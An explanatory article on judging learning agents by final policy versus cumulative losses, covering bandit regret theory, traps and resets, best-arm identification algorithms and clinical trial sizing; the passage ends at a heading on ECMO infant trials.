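# Learning agents judged only on their final policy, and the costs of exploring without regard to performance

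## Two ways to judge an agent that is still learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Any such system performs badly at first, so whoever builds or studies one has to decide whether the early failures count. One standard adds up everything the system earned and lost from its first attempt onward. The other measures only how well the system behaves once learning has ended. A system judged only at the end is free to try many more things, which often leads to better final behaviour. But it may also wreck equipment or injure people while it learns, and the final score does not include that damage.

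### Agents, policies and episodes

The agent is the learner, and its environment is everything it interacts with. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes the interaction as a loop. At each step the agent observes the environment and picks an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in that situation. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, or after each history of observations and actions. A crude policy for a cleaning robot might be to vacuum if the floor ahead is dirty and otherwise to turn left. Learning means replacing one policy with a better one, which is one with a higher expected sum of rewards. The agent's final policy is the one it has, or recommends, when learning stops.

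The standard mathematical model for this problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A chess position is nearly a state in this sense, because what can happen next depends almost entirely on the board rather than on the moves that led there. The agent usually does not know the probabilities, which is why it has to learn.

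Many tasks are divided into episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as a game of chess, after which the environment returns to a starting state. Episodes can vary in length. Murphy gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, where the length depends on the chatbot's choices and the user's replies. Other tasks, such as controlling a building's heating, are continual, meaning they have no natural end.

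### Cumulative regret and simple regret

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which the two standards differ. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine, and the problem involves a row of these machines, each with its own unknown average payout. It amounts to a Markov decision process with a single state, since pulling an arm yields a payout and changes nothing else. A player can use each pull to exploit, by playing the machine that has done best so far, or to explore, by playing another machine to learn more about it.

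Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give both standards an exact form. Let $\mu_i$ be the average payout of machine $i$ and $\mu^*$ the highest of these averages. Let $I_t$ be the machine that the player tries in round $t$, and $J_n$ the machine that the player recommends after $n$ rounds. Cumulative regret is the total shortfall over all the rounds of learning:

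$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t})$$

Simple regret is the shortfall in one use of the recommendation:

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

Suppose that two machines give 0.8 and 0.4 points per pull on average, and that a player pulls each one five times. Compared with the best possible play, the pulls of the better machine add nothing to cumulative regret and the pulls of the worse one add 0.4 each, for a total of 2. The player then recommends a machine. Simple regret is 0 if it is the better one and 0.4 if it is the worse one. Both measures compare the machines' averages, not the points received, so a pull of the worse machine adds 0.4 to cumulative regret even if it happens to score well.

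The ten pulls affect simple regret only through what the player learns from them. Suppose each pull pays either one point or nothing, and the player recommends the machine with more wins, tossing a coin if they tie. After five pulls of each, this player recommends the wrong machine about 9% of the time, for an expected simple regret of 0.037. A more impatient player tries each machine twice, picks one in the same way, and stays with it for the remaining six pulls. That player's expected cumulative regret is only about 1.3, but after just two pulls of each machine the choice is wrong about 21% of the time, and expected simple regret more than doubles, to 0.085. Bubeck and colleagues proved a general theorem that a tighter guarantee on cumulative regret implies a larger lower bound on simple regret.

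Researchers call learning "pure exploration" when they judge it by simple regret, or by whether the player found the best option, rather than by cumulative regret. The first two criteria differ when options are close. If the machines pay 0.80 and 0.79, a player who recommends the second has failed to find the best option, but the simple regret is only 0.01.

The right measure depends on the consequences of mistakes made during learning. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of several formulas for a skin cream. A wrong treatment can seriously harm a patient in the trial, so cumulative regret is the right measure there. The cream's maker tests the formulas before selling any, so it cares about the quality of the one it eventually sells.

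Sometimes the physical situation separates an exploration phase, in which the agent gathers information and its own results do not count, from the phase in which they do. *Simple Regret Minimization for Contextual Bandits* (Deshmukh, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) considers a small satellite with several magnetic-field sensors, all disturbed by the satellite's own electric currents. A scheduler has to pick one sensor at a time. In parts of the orbit the true field is known, for instance where the Earth shields the satellite from disturbances caused by the sun. There the scheduler can check a sensor against the true value, and a bad choice does no harm because the field is already known. In the rest of the orbit, the estimates matter and the scheduler gets no feedback.

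*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for agents that move through many states, using the example of a household robot. Its "deployment" evaluation measures how well the robot can clean a messy home with the policy it has learned. Its "continuing" evaluation measures how clean the home stays over the robot's whole working life, including the time it spends learning. The formal version of deployment evaluation is a little stricter than simple regret, because it adds up the shortfall of the agent's best current policy at every moment of training and so favours fast learners. It still leaves out in-task performance, meaning the reward the agent earns and the harm it does while learning. Sharma and colleagues remark that an algorithm can typically optimise only one of the two evaluations.

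### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

A final policy may include exploration. If a robot has to fetch a cup in a kitchen it has never seen, a good policy opens cupboards until it finds the cups. It will do this in every new kitchen, even long after training is over. Gathering information during a single attempt in this way is called within-episode exploration.

Across-episode exploration is variation between training attempts that the learning algorithm produces to find out what earns reward. A common method, ε-greedy, replaces the action that currently looks best with a random one in a small fraction ε of steps. A robot that swings its arm at random one time in twenty may discover a faster way to open a door, but it may also break a plate. Once training ends, engineers can switch off the random actions and keep the policy.

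Simple regret therefore treats the two kinds of exploration differently. The time the robot spends opening cupboards is part of the final policy's performance, so a policy that searches wastefully scores worse. The plate broke during training, so only a measure that includes training counts it. Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for learning that limits the harm done during learning, though they have disagreed about which of the two kinds of exploration the term should cover.

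### Traps, resets and ergodicity

A bad pull doesn't change a slot machine, but in a world with many states an action can change what is possible afterwards, sometimes permanently. A trap is a situation from which the agent can never get back to what it could have achieved before. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. In the starting state, action *a* gives 1 point at every step. Action *b* moves the agent permanently to the other state, where every action gives 0. After taking *b* once, the agent misses out on 1 point per step forever, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to time however well it behaves afterwards.

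A second environment could be identical except that *a* and *b* swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, and whichever action it tries first is fatal in one of the two environments. So no algorithm can guarantee avoiding traps in an arbitrary unknown environment. Kosoy concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge, or help from someone who has it.

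A reset gets around the difficulty. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines resets as outside interventions, often costly, that restore the system to one particular state, and proposes counting them alongside regret when comparing algorithms. Resets matter for learning as well as for repair, since an agent cannot learn to behave well in a state it can never revisit. A reset takes almost no effort in a simulator, but with a physical robot a person has to do it, for example by picking a dropped object up off the floor. *Leave no Trace* (2017) reduces this labour by training a second policy to return the robot to its start. The robot gets outside help only after that policy has failed a set number of times. Raising that number saves interventions, but a robot that really is stuck then waits longer for help and learns nothing in the meantime.

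Standard experiments rely heavily on resets. Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. A more realistic schedule for a working robot would be a reset every few hours or days, which means every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. In their tests, standard algorithms performed worse as resets became rarer.

An environment needs no such outside help if it is ergodic, meaning that some policy can reach any state from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe this as a world in which "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Many guarantees for exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, because an algorithm can then safely favour whatever it has seen least. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration.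 A crashed model helicopter cannot take off again by itself, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot ski back up. If a reset is available, it provides a way back from every state to the start.

The word "ergodic" has another meaning, from the theory of random processes. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over single trips, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe one 80. But with a single robot and no replacement, the safe route has the higher expected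 total from the twenty-third trip on, and a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred trips. The direct route has the higher per-trip average because that average is calculated as if the robot were reset to working order before every trip.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without resets, concludes that such agents inevitably end up stuck whenever they cannot avoid irreversible hazards completely. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of falling into an irreversible state at step $t$, the chance of still being free after many steps is the product of the factors $(1-\varepsilon_t)$. With a constant risk this product does shrink to zero, but the conclusion is too strong in general. An agent that halved its risk at every step, starting from 1%, would have about a 98% chance of never getting stuck. The outcome depends on whether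 the agent can learn about the danger that fast without running into it.

### Three assumptions behind a separate exploration phase

To let an agent explore without regard to its results, and then to judge it by the final policy alone, is to assume the following:

1. Losses during learning do not matter, either because nothing of value is at stake or because someone has agreed to bear them.
2. The world can be reset, so that no mistake made while exploring limits what the agent can learn or do later.
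3. The final policy then remains in use for long enough, and in conditions enough like those in which the agent learned, to repay the exploration.

For slot machines the relation between the first and last of these is a matter of arithmetic. If $m$ is the number of pulls after learning ends, and $c$ is the weight given to losses during learning, the total loss is

$$c\,R_n + m\,r_n$$

Judging by simple regret alone means setting $c$ to 0, and then the player who splits ten pulls evenly does better than the impatient one even if only a single pull follows. With $c$ at 1, a point lost during learning counts as much as one lost later. The impatient player then does better when few pulls follow, and the even split is better if at least fifteen follow. A long period of use can thus justify heavy losses during exploration even for someone who counts every loss. But this calculation assumes that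 the machines keep their payouts. If the casino changes them when learning ends, $r_n$ measures performance only under the old payouts.

The formula has no term for traps, because no pull of a slot machine does lasting damage. In a world with traps, one loss during exploration can carry over into all $m$ later uses, so we have to assume separately that the agent can be reset. Some theoretical work avoids the issue by redefining regret, comparing the agent at each moment only with the best it could still do from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) objects that this measure permits catastrophic errors, as long as the agent does the best it still can afterwards.

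Training in simulation makes resets easy and losses harmless, but its success depends almost entirely on how closely the simulator resembles the world. Kosoy gives spaceship control, surgery and rescue work as examples of tasks where that resemblance may be missing. If no simulation captures the physical world closely enough for these tasks, the agent has to do some of its learning where a mistake can be fatal.

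## Finding the best of several options by sampling

A row of slot machines has no traps and never needs a reset, so the only decision is how to divide the pulls among the machines. Bubeck and colleagues trace the idea of simple regret to an observation about computer Go. MoGo, a Go program of the 2000s, chose each move by simulating many possible continuations, and divided its limited computing time among them with a method that keeps cumulative regret low. But a simulated game takes the same computing time whether the program wins or loses it, so there is no reason to avoid bad moves during simulation.

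### The game and two ways to play it

In each round of the game, the player pulls one machine, sees the payoff, and recommends a machine. The game eventually stops, possibly without warning, and only the latest recommendation counts. A strategy therefore needs an allocation rule, which picks the machine to pull, and a recommendation rule, which picks the machine to recommend. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each machine draws them independently from its own fixed distribution.

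The simplest allocation rule is uniform sampling, which pulls the machines in turn so that each gets the same number of pulls. The natural recommendation is then the machine with the highest average reward so far.

The main alternative is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", which researchers designed to keep cumulative regret low. Before round $t$ it calculates an index for each machine $i$:

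$$B_{i,t} = \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{T_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the machine's average payoff so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that sets how much the player explores. UCB pulls the machine with the highest index, and a machine it has never pulled has an infinite index. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty in their survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. The player acts as if each machine were as good as the data plausibly allow.

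Suppose that $\alpha$ is 2 and that after 99 rounds one machine has averaged 0.6 over 79 pulls and another has averaged 0.5 over 20. The first has an index of 0.94 and the second an index of 1.18, so UCB pulls the second, which has the lower average but the larger uncertainty. Each pull of a machine shrinks its uncertainty, and $\ln t$ grows slowly, so UCB returns to an inferior machine less and less often. If a machine's average is 0.4 below the best, its expected number of pulls is provably at most about 350 in the first thousand rounds and about 700 in the first million. Cumulative regret then grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, which Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 is the best achievable rate.

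### Why low cumulative regret limits simple regret

Low cumulative regret helps with the final recommendation, up to a point. A player that has spent 99% of its pulls on the best machine could pick one of those pulls at random, recommend the machine it used, and be right 99% of the time. Under this rule, expected simple regret equals expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, so UCB's simple regret can shrink at least as fast as $(\ln n)/n$.

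The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues limits how much faster it can shrink. Suppose that a strategy comes with a guarantee: for every possible set of machines that pay either 1 or 0, its expected cumulative regret after $n$ rounds is at most $C\varepsilon(n)$. Here $\varepsilon$ is some function of the number of rounds, and the constant $C$ may depend on the machines. Now take any three or more such machines whose chances of paying are all different, with none equal to 1. Then there are a constant $D$ and an ordering of the machines for which

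$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best machine and the second best. A tighter guarantee therefore raises this minimum, whatever recommendation rule the player uses.

The proof turns on an unlucky run in which the best machine happens to pay nothing every time the player tries it. For a machine that pays half the time, the chance of 14 failures in a row is $0.5^{14}$, or about 0.00006. That is small, but the chance falls only as the player keeps pulling, and a player with low cumulative regret won't keep pulling. From the player's side, the unlucky run looks exactly like a casino in which this machine never pays at all. In that casino every pull of it is a mistake, and each one costs $\mu_2$, the average payoff of the second-best machine. The guarantee covers that casino as well, so the player can afford at most $C\varepsilon(n)/\mu_2$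 pulls there on average. It must therefore give up on the machine equally early in the unlucky run, which means that the run has a probability of at least

$$(1-\mu_1)^{C\varepsilon(n)/\mu_2}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the best machine's chance of paying.

A stubborn player might still recommend a machine that has never paid. To deal with this case, Bubeck and colleagues suppose that the worst machine has also paid nothing, and they bound the probability of that in the same way. The best and the worst machine now have the same record of failures, and swapping their positions would change nothing that the player can see. Whatever recommendation rule it uses, the player cannot name the best machine more than half the time on average over the two arrangements. Each wrong recommendation costs at least $\Delta$. Multiplying these factors gives the theorem, with

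$$D = C\left(\frac{1}{\mu_2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\mu_1} + \frac{1}{\mu_2-\mu_K}\ln\frac{1}{1-\mu_K}\right)$$

where $\mu_K$ is the worst machine's chance of paying.

The argument also shows why the theorem needs its conditions. No machine can pay every time, because such a machine could never have the unlucky run. There must be a third machine so that pulling either of the two failed ones is a mistake. And the result can hold only for some ordering of the machines, because a player who always recommends the leftmost machine has zero simple regret whenever that machine is the best.

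For UCB, $\varepsilon(n)$ is $\ln n$, and $e^{-D\ln n}$ equals $n^{-D}$, so simple regret can shrink no faster than a fixed power of $n$. In a million rounds, $\ln n$ is about 14, so a player who pulls a doubtful machine about $\ln n$ times runs the 0.00006 risk worked out above. Uniform sampling of three machines would pull each one 333,333 times in those rounds, and the chance that a machine with even odds fails every time would be less than $10^{-100{,}000}$.

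Bubeck and colleagues proved a matching upper bound for uniform sampling with $K$ machines, where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between machine $i$ and the best:

$$\mathbb{E}\,r_n \le \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \Delta_i\, e^{-\Delta_i^2 \lfloor n/K \rfloor}$$

This decay is exponential. For two machines with averages of 0.8 and 0.4, the bound is 0.00013 after 100 pulls and 0.000000045 after 200. If simple regret shrank as $n^{-2}$, doubling the pulls would only divide it by four. The bound is also loose. After ten pulls it is 0.18, while the true simple regret for win-or-lose machines is 0.037. No strategy can make simple regret shrink faster than exponentially, but some can achieve a larger constant in the exponent than uniform sampling does.

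A UCB player can trade one kind of regret for the other by changing the parameter $\alpha$. If the player recommends the machine it has pulled most often, then for large enough $n$ the proven bound on simple regret shrinks roughly as $n^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 improves this from $n^{-2}$ to $n^{-4}$ but increases the main term of the cumulative regret bound by half. The decay is not exponential for any fixed $\alpha$.

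### How many pulls it takes for uniform sampling to win

In practice, UCB often does better than uniform sampling, even though the theorem seems to favor uniform sampling when only the final choice matters. Bubeck and colleagues ran two experiments with 20 machines each and averaged simple regret over 10,000 runs. Results were mixed for small numbers of rounds, up to about 80 in the first experiment, which gives each machine only four pulls under uniform sampling. At moderate numbers of rounds, UCB did better in both experiments. The plots don't show uniform sampling overtaking UCB, because by that point simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes below the computer's precision. Bubeck and colleagues therefore advise treating the theorem as a result about the limit of very many rounds.

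The formula for $D$ makes the theorem's lower bound on simple regret so small that it hardly constrains any strategy. For example, if three machines pay with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and a strategy's cumulative regret is at most $\ln n$, then $C$ is 1 and the theorem guarantees a simple regret of at least 0.0000001 after 100 rounds. Real algorithms have a larger $C$, which lowers the bound further.

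Uniform sampling wastes many pulls when there are many machines. With 20 machines and 200 pulls, it gives each machine ten pulls, even those that are obviously bad after five. UCB soon concentrates on the few good machines, where the player needs more data to tell them apart. With only two machines, uniform sampling wastes few pulls, which is why the even split could beat the impatient player after just ten pulls in the earlier example. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the Go program MoGo reached world-class level with a method derived from UCB. This fits the same pattern, since a Go position offers many moves and the program has limited time.

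The exponential rate also depends on the gap between the machines. The exponent contains the square of the gap, so if two machines differ by 0.01, the bound for uniform sampling hardly falls until each has been pulled about 10,000 times. For any number of rounds $n$, the $K$ machines can be just close enough together to be hard to distinguish, so every strategy has a worst-case expected simple regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{K/n}$. Uniform sampling and UCB both come within logarithmic factors of this lower bound, so neither has a large advantage in the worst case.

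### Successive Rejects

A player who cares only about the recommendation can combine even sampling with early elimination of bad machines. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed an algorithm of this kind, called Successive Rejects, for a player who knows the number of pulls in advance. ("Arm" is the field's usual word for a machine.) It works as follows:

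1. All $K$ machines start out active, and the algorithm divides the pulls into $K-1$ phases of lengths that it sets beforehand.
2. In each phase, it pulls every active machine equally often.
3. At the end of the phase, it permanently drops the active machine with the lowest average over all its pulls so far.
4. After the last phase one machine remains, and the algorithm recommends it.

With four machines and 100 pulls, the first phase gives each machine 16 pulls. The second gives 5 more to each of the three remaining machines, and the third gives 10 more to each of the final two, for a total of 99. The last two machines therefore get 31 pulls each, compared with 25 under uniform sampling.

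How hard it is to find the best machine depends on all the gaps together. To tell apart two machines whose averages differ by $\Delta$, a player needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, because the random error in an average of $m$ payoffs is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ and has to fall below the gap. The complexity of the whole problem is the sum of these quantities over the inferior machines:

$$H = \sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

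where $i^*$ is the best machine. Successive Rejects has a simple regret of order $\exp(-c\,n/(H\ln K))$ for some constant $c$, so it needs a number of pulls somewhat larger than $H$.

Suppose a player faces 20 machines, of which one is 0.1 behind the best and the other 18 are 0.4 behind. The second-best machine contributes 100 to $H$ and the other 18 contribute 6.25 each, for a total of 212.5. Multiplying by $\ln 20$ gives about 640. For uniform sampling the figure is $K/\Delta^2$, or 2,000, because every machine gets as many pulls as the second-best. These figures leave out constant factors, but they show how much a player can reduce the number of pulls by dropping clearly worse machines early.

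Audibert and colleagues also proposed a version of UCB that explores far more than the usual one, and they proved that both it and Successive Rejects are optimal up to a logarithmic factor. It does about as well as Successive Rejects, but they point out that it has a parameter the user must set according to the difficulty of the problem, which the user cannot observe. Successive Rejects has no such parameter. According to Bandyopadhyay's 2022 seminar abstract, *Best arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Carpentier and Locatelli later improved the lower bound to match what Successive Rejects achieves.

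Eliminating bad machines early also happens to reduce losses during learning. If four machines average 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 and the algorithm drops them in the right order, the 99 pulls above have a cumulative regret of 15.8, compared with 20 for 100 pulls of uniform sampling. But the phases grow in proportion to the total number of pulls, so cumulative regret does too. With a million pulls, Successive Rejects would use about 16% of them on the worst machine, while UCB would pull that machine only hundreds of times.

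### Stopping when the answer is certain enough

Successive Rejects tries to minimize the chance of error within a fixed budget of pulls. In the fixed-confidence version of the problem, the player instead chooses a tolerable chance of error, such as 5%, and tries to achieve it with as few pulls as possible. A cosmetics company comparing skin creams has a fixed-budget problem if it can afford exactly 500 tests, and a fixed-confidence problem if it can keep testing but must be 95% sure of its choice before launch. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, trace the search for the best arm back to the 1950s.

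Even-Dar and colleagues proposed a standard algorithm for this version, called Successive Elimination, in 2002. The University of Washington lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* describe how it works. In every round, the player pulls each active machine once and updates the confidence interval around its average, a range that very probably contains the true value. The player then drops any machine whose results are clearly below the current leader's, and stops when only one machine is left. The intervals must remain valid across all rounds, because the player checks them after each one and would otherwise have many chances to be misled by a lucky streak.

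Successive Rejects drops a machine on schedule even if the two lowest averages are nearly equal, because it has to finish within its budget. Successive Elimination drops a machine only when there is enough evidence that it is worse, so it may run for a very long time if two machines are almost the same. Users can avoid this by accepting any machine within a small distance of the best one. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi put the number of pulls that Successive Elimination needs at roughly $H$ times a logarithmic factor, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that no algorithm can do much better. $H$, the sum of inverse squared gaps, therefore measures difficulty in both versions of the problem.

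### Keeping both regrets low

A player who cares about both regrets can explore in some rounds and play the best machine it knows in the others. Bubeck and colleagues analyse a schedule in which the player explores once and plays its current recommendation once, then explores again and plays its new recommendation twice, then explores a third time and plays the next recommendation three times, and so on. The player learns only from the exploring rounds, which make up 140 of the first 10,000.

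They use this schedule to prove that the two goals are compatible in a weak sense. If some strategy can drive simple regret to zero in every environment of a given class, then some strategy can also drive the average regret per round to zero in all of them. This holds even for a continuum of options, such as the positions of a dial. A player can succeed at both goals by trying more and more positions, provided the average payoff changes continuously along the dial. If the average payoff may jump anywhere, no strategy succeeds at either goal, because there may be only one good position among infinitely many bad ones.

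But the schedule is not the best for either regret. Suppose the player uses it on finitely many machines and samples them uniformly in the exploring rounds. Cumulative regret then grows as $\sqrt{n}$, like the number of exploring rounds, whereas UCB's grows as $\ln n$. Simple regret shrinks like $e^{-c\sqrt{n}}$, faster than any fixed power of $n$ but slower than uniform sampling's $e^{-cn}$. Setting $\varepsilon(n)$ to $\sqrt{n}$ in the theorem gives a lower bound of the same form, so the schedule's simple regret is about as low as its cumulative regret allows, apart from the constants.

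Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021) study this compromise directly in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They fix the number of rounds and ask how little cumulative regret is possible for a given chance of recommending the wrong machine. They prove that no algorithm can be optimal in both respects at once. Their algorithm, another variant of UCB, has a parameter that controls the balance between the two goals, and at suitable settings it achieves the best possible order of growth for one or the other.

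Krishnamurthy, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, prove a related limit for contextual bandits, in which the player sees some information about each case before it acts, as a shopping site knows something about a visitor before it chooses an offer. No algorithm can combine the best possible worst-case guarantee on cumulative regret with a guarantee on simple regret that becomes tighter when the problem is easy. A player with the first guarantee explores too little to benefit from an easy problem. Their algorithms also have a parameter that sets the weight of each regret.

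Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, include the decision of when to stop in the problem. Their model counts the outcomes of people in the experiment and of those who receive the chosen treatment afterwards. For large populations, they derive the best achievable performance and show that an existing algorithm, top-two Thompson sampling, can reach it for a wide range of objectives. This algorithm divides its trials between a likely best option and a likely challenger, and the user only has to adjust the proportion. They also find that an experiment can often be much shorter with little increase in regret during or after it. So although no algorithm is optimal for both regrets, a good compromise may increase each only slightly.

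### Choosing which cases to learn from

If losses during learning don't count, the player in a contextual problem can also choose which cases to study. Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, give medication as an example. The context is a patient's age, weight and medical history, the action is a dose, and the final policy has to choose a good dose for each new patient. Earlier algorithms took patients as they came and chose only the doses to test. Brunskill and colleagues let the player choose the patients too, assuming it already knows how common each kind of patient is.

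A linear contextual bandit model describes each combination of context and action by $d$ numbers and treats the expected reward as a weighted sum of these numbers with unknown weights. After $T$ observations, the learner estimates the weights by regression. Its policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward in each context. The bound on this policy's simple regret depends on how uncertain the predictions still are, averaged over the contexts in which the policy will be used.

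Brunskill and colleagues first prove a limit on what the learner can achieve when contexts arrive on their own. The expected value of their uncertainty measure is then at least about $d/T$, however cleverly the learner chooses its actions. Their algorithm instead calculates, before it sees any reward, how often to sample each combination so that the uncertainty is as small as possible where the policy will need it. This replaces $d$ with a number $\mathcal{C}$ that depends on the problem and is never larger than $d$. With enough observations, the bound on simple regret becomes

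$$\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\beta\,\mathcal{C}/T}\right)$$

where $\beta$ comes from the regression and $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula omits constant and logarithmic factors. In the worst case $\mathcal{C}$ equals $d$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

The gain can be large if important cases are rare. In one constructed family of problems, samples from the single common context give no information about the rare ones. With $d$ at 50, the common context makes up 98% of cases and each of 49 rare contexts turns up once in 2,500, so a learner that takes cases as they come rarely sees any given rare context. The best design samples each context in proportion to the square root of its frequency, which gives each rare context about 1% of the samples, or 25 times its natural share. $\mathcal{C}$ is then about 3.9 instead of 50. It never exceeds 4 in this family, and the bound improves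 by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. In this example, though, a policy that chose wrongly in every rare context would lose only 0.02 points per use on average, because those contexts hardly ever occur.

Tests on existing data suggest that the advantage isn't limited to constructed cases. One dataset covers more than 5,000 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause internal bleeding if the dose is too high and allow clots if it is too low. The policy has to assign each patient a low, medium or high dose. Giving everyone the same dose is wrong for 38% of patients, even with the best choice of dose. To reach the same accuracy as the new algorithm, the methods that took patients as they came often needed 5,000 more observations. In a second test, on recommending jokes, they sometimes needed 1,500 more. Brunskill and colleagues expect that the true rewards in these datasets don't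 follow their linear model. If so, their proofs don't strictly apply to either test.

The method also depends on the final policy being used on the mix of cases that the learner planned for. If the assumed frequencies are wrong, the bound gets worse, with $\mathcal{C}$ growing by an amount of order $d$ times the distance between the assumed and true distributions. With 50 dimensions and a distance of 0.1, this adds about 5, ignoring constant factors, to a value that could have been below 4.

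Brunskill and colleagues give no bound on cumulative regret, and they recommend other algorithms to anyone who wants to keep it low. They also explain why letting the learner choose its cases makes sense only in pure exploration. If losses during learning counted, the learner could keep its cumulative regret low by picking one easy patient type, finding the right dose for it, and treating that type forever, without learning how to treat any other type.

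## Clinical trials, where the test subjects' outcomes count

In medicine, learning and treating often happen at the same time. Bubeck and colleagues contrast testing a skin cream with a disease trial, in which every subject is ill and is treated during the test. Such a trial usually also matters to people who fall ill later and receive whichever treatment did better. If it is too short, it spares its own subjects but makes these later patients more likely to receive the worse treatment.

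### The patient horizon

Anscombe (1963), a statistician reviewing a book on medical trials, put both groups into one calculation. Suppose that $N$ patients will receive one of two treatments, whose average outcomes differ by $\Delta$. Doctors first treat $n$ pairs of patients, giving one member of each pair treatment A and the other treatment B. The remaining $N-2n$ patients all get the treatment that did better in the trial. Compared with giving everyone the better treatment from the start, the expected loss is

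$$\Delta\,[\,n + (N-2n)\,P(\text{wrong choice})\,]$$

The first term counts the trial patients who get the inferior treatment, and the second counts the later patients expected to get it. This is the earlier formula $c\,R_n + m\,r_n$ with $c = 1$ and $m = N-2n$, so a patient in the trial counts as much as a later one.

Statisticians call $N$ the patient horizon. Colton (1963), in *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, explains that it is finite because doctors use the chosen treatment only until a new one is ready for testing. They can estimate $N$ if they know how many new cases arise each year and roughly how long the next treatment will take to arrive.

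If two treatments cure 60% and 40% of patients, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The bound for uniform sampling in the previous section implies that the chance of choosing the worse treatment after $n$ pairs of patients is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2}$. With 10,000 patients, the expected loss is then at most about 56 cures if the trial has 100 pairs, and 41 if it has 200. With 500 patients, the figures are about 21 and 40. In both cases, the extra 100 pairs lead to 20 more lost cures during the trial. They reduce the bound on later losses from 36 cures to less than one in the larger population, but in the smaller population that bound is only about one cure even with 100 pairs.

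The bound overstates the risk of error, though. After 100 pairs, it puts the chance of choosing the wrong treatment at no more than 1.8%, while the true chance is about 0.2%. With the true probabilities, the best trial size is close to 100 pairs for 10,000 patients and about 36 pairs for 500. In the larger population, a trial of 36 pairs would lose about 90 cures, compared with 24 for a trial of 100. Larger losses during a trial can be justified when more patients will be treated afterward.

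### When nobody knows the size of the difference

These calculations take $\Delta$ as known, but in practice the trial has to reveal it. Colton therefore also treats the difference as a random quantity, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If individual outcomes vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best number of pairs is

$$n^* = \frac{N}{3+\sqrt{9+4R}}, \qquad R = \frac{N\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

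With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $\sigma_0$ at 0.2, this gives 31 pairs for 500 patients, 168 for 10,000 and about 1,760 for a million. The trial grows roughly as the square root of $N$, so its share of all patients falls from 12% to 0.4%. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) cites later work that found the same square-root growth for many other kinds of outcome. Large populations justify large trials because even a small difference between treatments adds up over a million patients, and small differences take many observations to detect.

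Colton also proved that the best trial of fixed size never includes more than a third of the patients. If the difference between the treatments is tiny, the trial's advantage over a coin toss in picking the better one grows like $\sqrt{n}$, while the number of people who can benefit is $N-2n$. Their product is largest when $n$ is a sixth of $N$, which puts a third of all patients in the trial. A larger difference can be detected with fewer pairs.

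A trial of fixed size continues even if one treatment is far ahead after twenty pairs. Anscombe's own version is sequential, so the doctors look at the results after each pair and may stop at any time. *Sequential medical trials* (Lai, Levin and colleagues, 1980) studied stopping rules and found all three "markedly superior" to any fixed size. Such rules work best when results arrive quickly. Anscombe's model assumes that doctors see each outcome immediately, and that the treatments have the same costs and side effects.

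### The ECMO trials in newborn infants

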